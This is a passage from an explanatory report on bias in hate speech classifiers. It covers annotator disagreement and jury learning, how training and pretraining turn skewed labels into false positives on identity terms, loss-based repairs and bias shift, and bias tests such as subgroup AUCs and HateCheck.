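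*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) predicts each annotator's labels separately. Its model has a shared part, which processes the post, and a small classifier, or head, for each annotator. Training on a label updates the shared part and the head of the annotator who gave it. For a new post, each head predicts its annotator's label. The model outputs the majority prediction, and the disagreement among the heads measures its uncertainty.

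Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) write in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* that modelling individual annotators helps to estimate how uncertain a prediction is, without a significant loss of accuracy. Gordon and colleagues write that it can also improve predictions of the majority vote.

The design suits datasets such as the Gab Hate Corpus, in which Prabhakaran and colleagues count 86,529 labels from 18 annotators. Each annotator's head would have about 4,800 labels to learn from on average. Many crowdworkers, however, label only a few dozen posts, which would give their heads far less to learn from.

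### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning for datasets of this second kind. Theirs had 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. There were 17,280 annotators, who rated about 31 comments each on average. The method works as follows:

1. A version of BERT trained on tweets turns the comment into numbers.
2. The model combines these with learned numbers for one annotator and for the groups that person reported belonging to, then predicts the rating the person would give. People with similar rating habits help the model learn about each other, much as in a film recommendation system.
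3. A moderator describes who should fill 12 seats, for example six women and six men, with each race equally represented.
4. The program draws matching annotators from the dataset and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries.
5. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. A score of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The error fell from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators, nearly closing the gap between the two groups.

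Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, to compose juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The share of non-white members in their juries was 2.9 times the share in the dataset. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Random pairs of annotators disagreed about the reversed comments 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

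The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing a jury, because the two systems also differ in design. Even without a specially chosen jury, the jury model predicted the average rating of ten annotators better than the ordinary classifier did (an error of 0.27 against 0.41). A fairer comparison would run the jury model twice, once with the moderator's jury and once with a jury that matched the dataset.

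### Do models learn who disagrees, and about what?

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the three kinds of training by fine-tuning two Arabic versions of BERT. They measured F1 against the majority label, and also the distance between the real and predicted shares of votes, 2|s − ŝ|, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, used the same distance in a competition on learning from disagreement, though its datasets covered tasks such as irony rather than hate speech. The averages for the two models on all three dialects were:

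| Training | F1 | Distance from the annotators' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.765 | 0.496 |
| Soft label | 0.774 | 0.462 |
| One output per annotator | 0.774 | 0.447 |

The differences in F1 are too small to support a conclusion. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. The models seem to have become less confident about all comments, without learning which ones people disagree about.

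A separate test supports this. The researchers ranked comments by how close each prediction was to an even split and checked whether contested comments came first. The best ROC AUC was 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a simple word-based model and 0.50 for chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, asked how many of the three annotators had said yes, predicted the votes best overall, with a distance of 0.398, but its ROC AUC for finding contested comments was only 0.54 to 0.62. A platform that wants to send divisive posts to human moderators can't yet rely on these models to find them.

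Models of individual annotators also tend to be less accurate for people who disagree more often with other annotators. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, several of them about hate speech. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the squared error by 0.025 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033), on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error. The number of labels a person had given made no significant difference.

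This is a serious limitation because these methods are supposed to preserve dissent. Some of the effect may come from careless annotators, who also disagree with others and whose labels no model could predict. The study relied on the dataset makers to exclude them.

### Objections to keeping the disagreement

A platform must either remove a post or leave it up, so it eventually has to combine the annotators' votes. Soft labels, separate heads and juries let the platform choose the rule for combining them after training and change it later, whereas a majority vote fixes the rule when the dataset is made. Majority voting is easier to defend under prescriptive guidelines, where a dissenting label suggests a mistake or an unclear instruction.

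Another objection is that groups are not uniform. Giving a jury seat to "a Black woman" may suggest that any Black woman would vote the same way. Gordon and colleagues reply that they model individuals for this reason. When they removed information about individuals and kept only groups, the average error was 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement over the ordinary classifier. They concede that a single verdict can still hide divisions within a group, and their interface shows how each juror compares with the rest of their group. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead clusters annotators by how much they agree with each other.

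Someone must also choose the jury, and the choice can decide the outcome. If a jury of 12 drawn from the imaginary pool has three members of B, an average of 45% of jurors would flag the post. With five, 55% would. Gordon and colleagues answer that every dataset already has a jury, even if nobody chose it deliberately, and that the jury in their own dataset was 74% white.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that majority voting typically favours a Western, white, male perspective. Prabhakaran and colleagues measured more modest differences. In a sentiment dataset, the average kappa between an annotator's labels and the majority labels was 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. There were no significant differences by gender or politics.

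Gordon and colleagues want platforms to publish the composition of their juries and let the people affected challenge it. They admit that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a platform could use the jury to evade blame for its own decisions. Jurors' personal details could also leak. Even if platforms published the composition, people could still dispute who had the right to choose the jurors.

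### An aggregation audit

An auditor can test whether the voting rule contributes to a bias if the dataset includes each annotator's labels. Founta's dataset includes only the winning label. Davidson's includes the number of votes for each label but not who cast them. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing every annotator's labels, preferably under an anonymous code, along with demographic details where this is safe and a description of how the annotators were recruited.

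With three annotators and two labels, an annotator is outvoted when the other two both choose the opposite label. For the post in the imaginary pool, this happens to members of B 32% of the time and to members of A 22% of the time. How often each group is outvoted when trying to flag the post matters more than these totals. In 30% of cases, a member of B flags the post and is outvoted, compared with 10% for a member of A.

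Prabhakaran and colleagues instead calculated kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority vote. In the sentiment data, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority. This measure somewhat overstates agreement, because each majority includes the annotator's own vote. For either measure, margins of error should again be based on the number of annotators, not the number of labels.

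An auditor can retrain the same model on the same posts but change how votes become labels. The rule could label a post hateful if one annotator votes that way, or only if all three do. It could also average the votes within each group of annotators, then give the groups equal weight. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, the share of comments labeled sexist is 24% if all three annotators must agree, 42% by majority vote and 58% if one vote is enough.

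Classifiers trained on more positive labels usually flag more posts. To separate this effect from a change in bias, the auditor sets the thresholds so that every version flags the same share of posts. The test posts need labels from several members of each group, and the auditor calculates error rates against each group's labels separately. If the gap in errors hardly changes from one voting rule to another, it probably comes from the sampling, the training or a bias that the annotators share. If the gap does change, the voting rule contributed to it, and the platform can see whose judgement each rule favours.

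About half of the three-person panels in the imaginary pool have no member of B, and no voting rule can recover the missing opinions. The auditor would need people from B to label at least a sample of the posts those panels labeled. After checking a jury model's predictions against the new labels, the auditor could use the model to predict how people from B would vote on the rest.

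## How does training turn skewed data into biased predictions?

Training adjusts a model's weights until it predicts the reference labels as well as possible. The model learns to use any feature that helps, including shortcuts such as a group's name.

### What the loss rewards

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the same cross-entropy as for soft labels, but with a single yes-or-no label for each post. Averaged over all N training posts, it is:

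loss = −(1/N) × sum over all posts of [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 if the reference label is "hateful" and 0 if it isn't, and p is the model's predicted probability of hate. A hateful post adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. If a model can't tell certain posts apart, it must give them the same probability. The loss is then lowest when that probability equals the share of those posts with a hateful label.

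Suppose 100 of 1,000 training posts are abusive. An identity term (a word that names a social group) occurs in 50 posts, 40 of them abusive. The odds of abuse are 100 to 900 (1 to 9) in the whole dataset but 40 to 10 (4 to 1) in posts with the term, so the term multiplies the odds by 36. Suppose a harmless sentence contains the term and otherwise only neutral words. A model that starts from the overall odds and multiplies them by a factor for each word gives the sentence odds of abuse of 1/9 × 36 = 4, or a score of 0.8.

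Training favors this shortcut because it lowers the loss. A model that gives every post a score of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325. If it uses only the identity term, it scores posts with the term 0.8 and all others 0.063, and the loss falls to 0.249. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. But the model flags all ten harmless posts that contain the term, so its false positive rate is 100% for those posts, even though it is only 1.1% across all harmless posts.

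A model that took the rest of the sentence into account could do better, but it has only ten harmless posts with the term to learn from. Those posts account for about 6% of the remaining loss, so reducing the other 94% will usually lower the average loss more.

### Small groups, class weights and thresholds

The training loss is an average over all posts, so a small group has little influence on it. If posts in one dialect make up 2% of the data, cutting the error rate on them by 20 percentage points raises overall accuracy by only 0.4 points (0.02 × 20). If the same change raised the error rate on all other posts by half a point, overall accuracy would fall slightly, and a developer who chose models by accuracy would reject the change.

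Cross-entropy also treats false positives and false negatives as equally serious, as Fillies and colleagues point out. Developers can change this with class weights, which make errors on one class count for more. In the example, a weight of 9 on abusive posts would give the two classes equal influence, but it would also multiply the predicted odds of abuse by 9 for every post. The harmless sentence with the identity term would then score 0.97 instead of 0.8. A sentence of only neutral words would score 0.5 instead of 0.1, so the identity term would still multiply the odds by 36. For a model that matches the label frequencies exactly, the weight has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1.

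Weighting posts by both label and group can counter the skew. If each of the ten harmless posts with the term counted 36 times, the odds that a post with the term is hateful would fall to 40 to 360, and the harmless sentence would score 0.1. But ten posts would then have the influence of 360, so the model might learn their peculiarities.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. The threshold would have to be above 0.8 to spare the harmless sentence, and the classifier would then miss any attack on another group that scored 0.7. Using the higher threshold only for posts with the term would avoid those misses. But a model that relies on the term alone gives all 50 of those posts the same score, so sparing the ten harmless ones would also mean missing the 40 attacks.

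### What pretrained models bring with them

BERT and similar models learn how people use words, including prejudiced uses, before they see any labelled posts. This bias seems likely to carry over to a hate speech classifier. To test this, researchers compare bias in the model's representations of words with bias in the finished classifier's errors.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, made this comparison with word embeddings that don't change with context. They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether male words are closer to career words and female words to family words. They made embeddings more or less biased, trained a classifier on each version, and compared each classifier's precision and recall on tweets about men and tweets about women.

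Across hundreds of models, no correlation between bias in word embeddings and bias in the applications that use them held for all tasks and languages. For English hate speech, the correlation with the recall gap was moderately positive when the embeddings were adjusted after training, but moderately negative when the training text was adjusted instead. The choice of measure may be part of the reason, since the distance between "woman" and "career" has no obvious bearing on whether a classifier recognises sexist abuse. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) notes that another measure, compression, did correlate with application bias to some degree in language models.

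*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test with RoBERTa. The team fine-tuned the model on nearly 130,000 Wikipedia comments and compared its false positive rates for 50 identity terms. To measure the pretrained model's bias, they had it complete sentences about people from each identity group and scored how negative the completions were.

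They then added random noise to the pretrained model's embeddings, or skipped pretraining altogether. This greatly changed the bias in the completions, but the classifiers still tended to produce false positives on the same terms. The correlation between the biases of the versions with and without pretraining was 0.64. The comparison isn't perfect, because the version without pretraining was much less accurate (67% against 94%).

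In a regression, a 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic comments among the fine-tuning comments that mentioned a group was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate. An increase of one standard deviation in the negativity of the completions was associated with a 3.7% higher rate.

Pretraining still limited how much changing the fine-tuning data could reduce bias. When Steed and colleagues removed every mention of the identity terms from that data, the model without pretraining lost its original pattern of bias (the correlation between the old and new patterns was 0.09), but the pretrained model kept it almost unchanged (0.93). The pretrained model even classified the single word "gay" as toxic, an association the researchers suspect it picked up from pejorative uses in its pretraining text.

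In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) suspected that earlier studies had missed a link because their test sets contained different comments about each group. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, on comments labelled for toxicity. They built a balanced test set by swapping identity words so that each group appeared in the same sentences.

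On this test set, one standard measure of bias in language models, CrowS-Pairs, correlated positively with the gaps in errors. A second measure, SEAT, correlated negatively, and a third, StereoSet, showed no consistent pattern. These results conflict, so they are weak evidence that pretrained bias predicts classifier bias. Skew in the fine-tuning data reportedly had more effect, with correlations of up to 0.99. But each correlation rests on only three points (gender, race and religion), none was statistically significant, and for BERT's false positive gap they were close to zero.

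They tried to repair the models with SentDebias, which removes the part of a model's representations that varies most with gender, race or religion. Applying it before fine-tuning mostly failed to reduce the corresponding gap, and applying it afterwards left classifiers that did little better than chance.

Fine-tuning on comments with swapped identity words worked better. ALBERT's gap in recall for religion fell from 0.109 to 0.011 with no loss of overall performance, but RoBERTa's gap in recall for race grew from 0.011 to 0.038. *Thesis Distillation* (2023), a summary of this line of research, acknowledges that the method may have done well because the test set was made with the same kind of swaps.

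Repairing the pretrained model sometimes helps. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) added a training stage that reduced bias on one or more tasks, then fine-tuned the model on a new task without further repairs. Steed and colleagues cite it as evidence that such a stage can reduce bias in later tasks. A measure closer to hate speech may also be more informative than WEAT. *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (Elsafoury, 2023) measured offensive stereotyping of marginalised groups and found that it affected the fairness of hate speech detection.

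### Changing what the model is trained to do

Developers can leave the data unchanged and add a term to the loss that penalises the shortcut. The best-known experiments with this method on hate speech date from 2020 to 2022 and used BERT or smaller models.

**Explanation regularisation** penalises a model for relying on identity terms by themselves. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, give each identity term w in a post an importance score, φ(w). This is how much the model's hate score falls when they mask the term, averaged over many sampled versions of the words around it. The loss becomes:

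loss = cross-entropy + α × sum over identity terms in the post of φ(w)²

The penalty is αφ², where φ is how much masking a term lowers the hate score, averaged over different contexts, and α sets the penalty's strength. A drop of 2 gives a penalty of 4α, while a drop of 0.5 gives 0.25α. Because φ is an average, the model can still learn that a term is part of an attack when it occurs with certain other words.

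Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on the Gab Hate Corpus with a list of 25 identity terms. They tested it on held-out Gab posts and on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained the terms. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so almost every flag was a false positive. The averages over ten runs were:

| Training | F1 on Gab posts | News articles flagged (%) |
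|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2 |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8 |
| Penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 9.9 |

The stronger penalty reduced false alarms about as much as deleting the terms did, but lowered F1 less. The articles that ordinary BERT flagged included one describing "black against black" hatred as a threat in Africa. News articles are written very differently from social media posts, though, so the test doesn't measure how often the repaired model would flag harmless posts on Gab.

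**Attention regularisation** needs no list of terms. BERT builds its representation of each word by combining information from all the words in the sentence, and its attention weights determine how much each word contributes. If nearly all the attention for "girl" stays on "girl", the model is largely ignoring the context. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, measure how widely attention is spread by its entropy, which is zero when all the attention is on one word and highest when it is spread evenly. They reward high entropy in every layer:

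loss = cross-entropy − α × sum over layers of the average attention entropy

They tested the method on template sentences, half of them hateful, that mentioned various groups. For each identity term, they calculated the ROC AUC, which is about 50% for a model that guesses. With an English misogyny dataset, their method raised the average from 71.0% for ordinary BERT to 80.1%. Kennedy's method reached 78.1%, but this fell to 68.6% when the researchers removed "woman" and "women" from its list of terms. The size of this drop is uncertain because the results of Kennedy's method varied a lot between runs.

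The results on the other two datasets are less encouraging. In Italian, the average rose from 47.3% to 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. On the third dataset, in which 88% of the training posts counted as hateful, it rose from 69.4% to 74.3%, but the repaired model's F1 for hateful template sentences was only 67.5, compared with 66.7 for flagging every sentence. The model apparently got better at ranking sentences but still flagged most of the harmless ones.

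**Adversarial training** tries to remove information about a group from the model's representation of a post. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used it for tweets in African American English. An encoder H turns a tweet x into numbers. A classifier C predicts its label y from those numbers, while a second classifier D, the adversary, predicts whether the tweet is in the dialect. Training alternates between improving D and adjusting H and C to minimise:

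α × loss(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) × loss(D(H(x)), 0.5)

The second part is lowest when the adversary can only guess, giving every tweet a probability of 0.5. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which put most of the weight on hiding the dialect. With Founta's data, the share of harmless tweets in the dialect that the model flagged as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%.

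With Davidson's data, the corresponding rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. The researchers point out that 97% of the dialect tweets in that test set had a toxic label, which left only 49 harmless ones, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. But the small sample doesn't explain why the rate also rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%, on a separate set of 20,000 dialect tweets. When almost every tweet in a dialect has the same label, a model has little chance to learn what distinguishes the dialect from abuse. The adversary could also still recognise the dialect to some extent throughout training, and hate speech accuracy dropped sharply when training continued for too long.

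### Bias shift

Trying to remove a bias from one word can move it to others. Suppose a developer replaces the identity term in the 1,000 posts with "person", which already occurs in 100 other posts, 10 of them abusive. "Person" now occurs in 150 posts, 50 of them abusive, so its score in an otherwise neutral sentence rises from 0.1 to 0.33. This now affects people who never mention the group.

Garg and colleagues found such a shift in Waseem and Hovy's data and call it "bias shift". They tested an existing method that replaces words closely linked to toxicity with more general ones, such as "Muslim" with "being", and trained a classifier before and after the change. They measured bias by giving the classifier each word on its own and calculating how far its toxicity score exceeded an acceptable level:

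| Words tested | Bias before replacement | Bias after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | 0.027 | 0 |
| Their replacements | 0.002 | 0.016 |

An evaluation limited to the original words would have shown no remaining bias. The amounts are small and come from one dataset and one method, so they show that a shift can happen but not how common or harmful it is.

Penalties in the loss could have a similar effect. With Kennedy's method, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance and "poisoned" rose 357, which makes sense for a model that has learned to detect dehumanising language. But "stayed" rose 5,606 places and "alive" 1,013, and both reached the top 20. In Attanasio and colleagues' test, Kennedy's method wrongly flagged a cheerful tweet containing "girl" and "hysterical" that ordinary BERT had classified correctly. An auditor could test these words, though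 neither result proves that the bias shifted.

### A learning-stage audit

An auditor can find out what training contributes to a bias by keeping the posts, labels and data splits fixed and changing only how the model learns. A useful set of models includes a simple word-based classifier, a neural model without pretraining, and two or more pretrained models. The auditor trains each with ordinary cross-entropy and at least one of them with a repaired loss. The auditor then sets the thresholds so that every version flags the same share of posts, as in an aggregation audit.

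Each version also needs to be trained with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of the training posts and the starting weights of the final layers. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), changing only the seed kept the balanced accuracy of DeBERTa-L, a large relative of BERT, between 0.79 and 0.80, but a measure of the difference in error rates between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A single training run could therefore have made the model look fairly even-handed or badly biased.

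Suppose the gap between groups has a standard deviation of 0.06 across seeds. With one run each of an ordinary and a repaired model, the difference between their gaps has a 95% margin of error of about 0.17, so even a repair that seemed to cut the gap by 0.10 might have done nothing. With ten runs of each, the margin is about 0.05. These margins cover only variation in training. A small test set, such as the 49 tweets in Davidson's data, adds more uncertainty.

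The pattern of results suggests where to look next:

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Every model has a similar gap | The bias is in the posts or labels | Audit the sampling and annotation |
| Only pretrained models have the gap | Pretraining contributes to it | Remove all posts with the term, retrain, and see if the gap remains |
| A repaired loss shrinks the gap | The model relied on a shortcut | Test other words for bias shift |
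| The gap varies widely between seeds | The data leave open which features the model uses | Choose among runs by their errors for each group, then test on new posts |

These explanations can overlap. A skewed dataset can produce a gap in every model, and a better loss may still reduce it.

The auditor should also find out which words the models rely on. Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by masking each one and averaging the change in score over many posts. An auditor can compare these rankings before and after a repair. To find words that nobody thought to list, Attanasio and colleagues look for those with the lowest average attention entropy in an ordinary fine-tuned model. Their English list included "girls", "shut" and "trying" as well as obvious insults. They warn that such lists can miss harmful terms and include harmless ones.

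A high ranking doesn't show that a word causes errors, since a slur may rank high because it is good evidence of hate speech. The auditor should therefore collect new harmless and hateful posts containing the suspicious words, including any words that rose in the ranking after a repair, and compare the error rates of the original and repaired models on those posts.

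## How is a trained classifier tested for bias?

To compare error rates between groups, an auditor needs test posts about each group and a metric for summarizing the results. The posts can be template sentences, short cases written by experts, real comments, or pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name.

### Template sentences

Dixon and colleagues built an early test of this kind for a pre-BERT convolutional neural network that scored Wikipedia comments for toxicity. The model gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", and the researchers traced the problem to the 127,820 comments it had learned from. They listed 51 identity terms and measured how often each occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column combines these frequencies with the overall toxicity rate, about 9.6%, to estimate roughly how many of the comments with each term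 were toxic.

| Term | Toxic comments containing it (%) | All comments containing it (%) | Comments with the term that are toxic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3.0 | 0.50 | 58 |
| queer | 0.30 | 0.06 | 48 |
| homosexual | 0.80 | 0.20 | 38 |
| muslim | 0.20 | 0.10 | 19 |
| atheist | 0.09 | 0.10 | 9 |
| heterosexual | 0.02 | 0.03 | 6 |

To repair the model, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages to the dataset from Wikipedia articles that contained the most skewed terms. This brought the toxic share for each of those terms down to the average for the whole dataset. Based on the figures in the table, "gay" alone would need roughly 3,200 passages. The researchers balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed the articles were harmless, then checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless.

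One test puts each identity term into templates such as "I hate all [identity]" (toxic) and "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" (harmless), producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so differences in the surrounding words can't explain a gap in the classifier's results between terms.

They summarised the gaps with the false positive equality difference. If FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set and FPR_t is the rate on sentences with term t, then:

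false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |FPR − FPR_t|

Suppose the overall false positive rate is 10% and the rates for three groups are 30%, 25% and 8%. The absolute differences from the overall rate are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.02, which add up to 0.37. Ten groups with a rate of 13.7% each would also give 0.37, although none of them is treated nearly as badly as the group with a 30% rate. A group with unusually few false positives also raises the total, because the sum ignores whether a group's rate is above or below the overall rate. An auditor should therefore report each group's rate alongside the total.

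Dixon and colleagues calculated the same measure for false negatives. They trained each version of the model ten times, including a control with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

| Training data | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 36.91 |
| With passages containing skewed terms | 52.94 | 30.73 |

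These totals are too large for a single model with 51 terms, so they are probably sums over the ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points on average before the repair and 10 after it. The control did no better than the original, so the improvement came from the choice of added passages, not from adding text in general.

### Measuring bias without a threshold

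Equality differences depend on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments, but a website may choose another or use the scores only to sort posts. ROC AUC, or AUC, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the chance that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one. An auditor can therefore calculate it by comparing every hateful post with every harmless post and counting ties as half. Dixon's repair barely changed the AUC on ordinary comments, from 0.960 to 0.959.

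Calculating the AUC separately for each group can hide a bias. In Dixon's imaginary example, the model scored every comment containing "short" too high, yet its AUC was 0.93 for each of the three words. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, solve this by also comparing posts that mention a group with the "background", meaning the posts that don't. They use three AUCs:

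- Subgroup AUC compares hateful and harmless posts that mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares hateful background posts with harmless posts that mention the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background posts with hateful posts that mention the group.

Here are invented scores for twelve harmless and twelve hateful posts:

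| Posts | Scores of harmless posts | Scores of hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Group A | 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Group B | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.55 |
| Group C | 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.80 |

Each AUC compares three hateful posts with three harmless ones, which makes nine pairs. For group A's BPSN AUC, one hateful background post scored 0.60, higher than one of A's harmless posts. Another scored 0.70, higher than two of them, and the third scored 0.90, higher than all three. The hateful post has the higher score in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

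| Group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Errors at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | two harmless posts flagged |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | two hateful posts missed |
| C | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | one harmless post flagged, two hateful posts missed |

A low BPSN AUC indicates a risk of false positives, because the classifier scores harmless posts about the group as high as hate speech in other posts. A low BNSP AUC indicates a risk of false negatives. Setting a separate threshold for each group would remove the errors for A and B, but no threshold would work for C, because the classifier can't separate hateful posts about C from harmless ones.

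The three AUCs don't detect a shift in scores that is too small to change the order of hateful and harmless posts. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which compares posts with the same label. It is 0.5 minus the chance that a background post scores higher than a post about the group. The gap is 0 if neither tends to score higher, and 0.5 if the posts about the group always do, as with A's harmless posts. Whether a small shift matters depends on how a website uses the scores.

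Borkan and colleagues tested the first and sixth versions of Perspective API's toxicity model. Jigsaw had trained the sixth with Dixon's repair. On template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". The first version's subgroup AUC was already 0.98 for both words, so it could tell toxic sentences about gay people from harmless ones but scored nearly all of them too high.

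Jigsaw also released 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels. For 450,000 of them, people had also marked which groups the comment referred to. These labels catch phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for "gay" would miss. The model did worse on these comments than on the templates, and its errors varied more between groups. The repair helped with short comments, where Jigsaw had added the most harmless text, but changed little overall. Even among short comments, scores did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups about which Jigsaw had added no harmless text.

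Naming a group does not always raise the false positive rate on real posts. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, marked group mentions in 1,954 English and Spanish audio clips and tested four systems. When clips mentioned a group, the false positive rate was higher for a word list but lower for Detoxify, a neural classifier that reads transcripts. An average over all groups can also hide differences between them. A system that used the audio flagged harmless clips less often overall when they mentioned a group, but more often when they mentioned Black people, and more often still when they mentioned white people.

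### Functional tests

Template tests measure how a word affects a classifier's output, but they give little evidence of whether the classifier can distinguish between uses of that word. Functional tests use short written cases that each check one ability, such as telling a slur from its reclaimed use. HateCheck covers 29 such abilities, chosen after a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people who worked on online hate for non-governmental organisations in Britain, the United States and Germany. Its 3,728 cases, most of them from templates, cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. At least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the cases.

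Many test cases pair a hateful sentence with a harmless one that uses the same word. For example, "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack, but "We fought hard for queer rights" is not. Other tests check whether a classifier can tell hate speech from a post that quotes it to condemn it, or from an insult aimed at one person for reasons unrelated to any group.

HateCheck tested two fine-tuned versions of BERT and two commercial services. The four classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless cases with reclaimed slurs correctly, and the commercial services did worst. Harmless swearing caused almost no errors. One plausible reason is that training data contain many harmless posts with swear words but few with reclaimed slurs.

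Later models vary widely in accuracy. In 2025, Melis and colleagues found that Llama 3 got 71% of the reclaimed-slur cases wrong and 94% of the posts that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Flan-T5 got 48% and 85% wrong. By September 2026, the four language models tested in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) each had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the whole HateCheck suite. Many of the remaining errors may be disagreements about definitions. All four models were wrong about the same case 9.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. These cases were concentrated among insults to individuals, which HateCheck counts as non-hateful.

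Reclaimed slurs in real posts remain difficult for classifiers. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems, including GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned labelled each post. None of the systems reliably matched the community's labels, and all did worst on slurs that Black communities had reclaimed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to guard models, because Llama Guard labels a post safe or unsafe and names a hazard category, but doesn't label a slur as reclaimed or derogatory. Chance and Chang therefore counted every "unsafe" label as meaning that the slur was derogatory, even though something else in the post might have triggered it.

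A functional test can reveal a classifier's weaknesses, but a high score does not show that the classifier works well on a platform. Perspective, for example, did far better on HateCheck than on HateDay's random tweets. HateCheck's sentences are short, clear and mostly hateful, unlike the posts a platform has to sort.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extends HateCheck to ten other languages. Native speakers wrote its 36,582 cases, adapting the English ones where a literal translation would sound wrong. The team tested XLM-T, a multilingual model fine-tuned on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Its F1 in Spanish, averaged over the two classes, was 84.7 on held-out posts from the training dataset but 69.5 on the new cases. It recognised negated hateful statements as harmless in 10% of cases in Hindi, its worst language on this test, and 44% in Mandarin,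 its best. Mandarin also had the highest overall F1, 71.5, although the model had seen no labelled Mandarin posts.

*SGHateCheck* (2024) used language models to translate and paraphrase HateCheck's templates into Singapore's four main languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, with native speakers correcting the translations. Of the twelve language models tested, OpenAI's o3 scored highest in all four of these languages, with an F1 between 80 and 89. Condemnations of hate speech were again among the hardest cases across models. Fine-tuning on local posts raised the F1 of Google's Gemma from 83 to 89 in Vietnamese but lowered that of Ministral, another open model, from 67 to 56 in Indonesian.

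Multilingual HateCheck and SEAHateCheck leave out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages they cover have no direct equivalents. Neither can therefore be used to test whether classifiers mislabel reclaimed slurs as hateful in other languages, as they do in English, where this is one of their worst errors.

### Swapping the group

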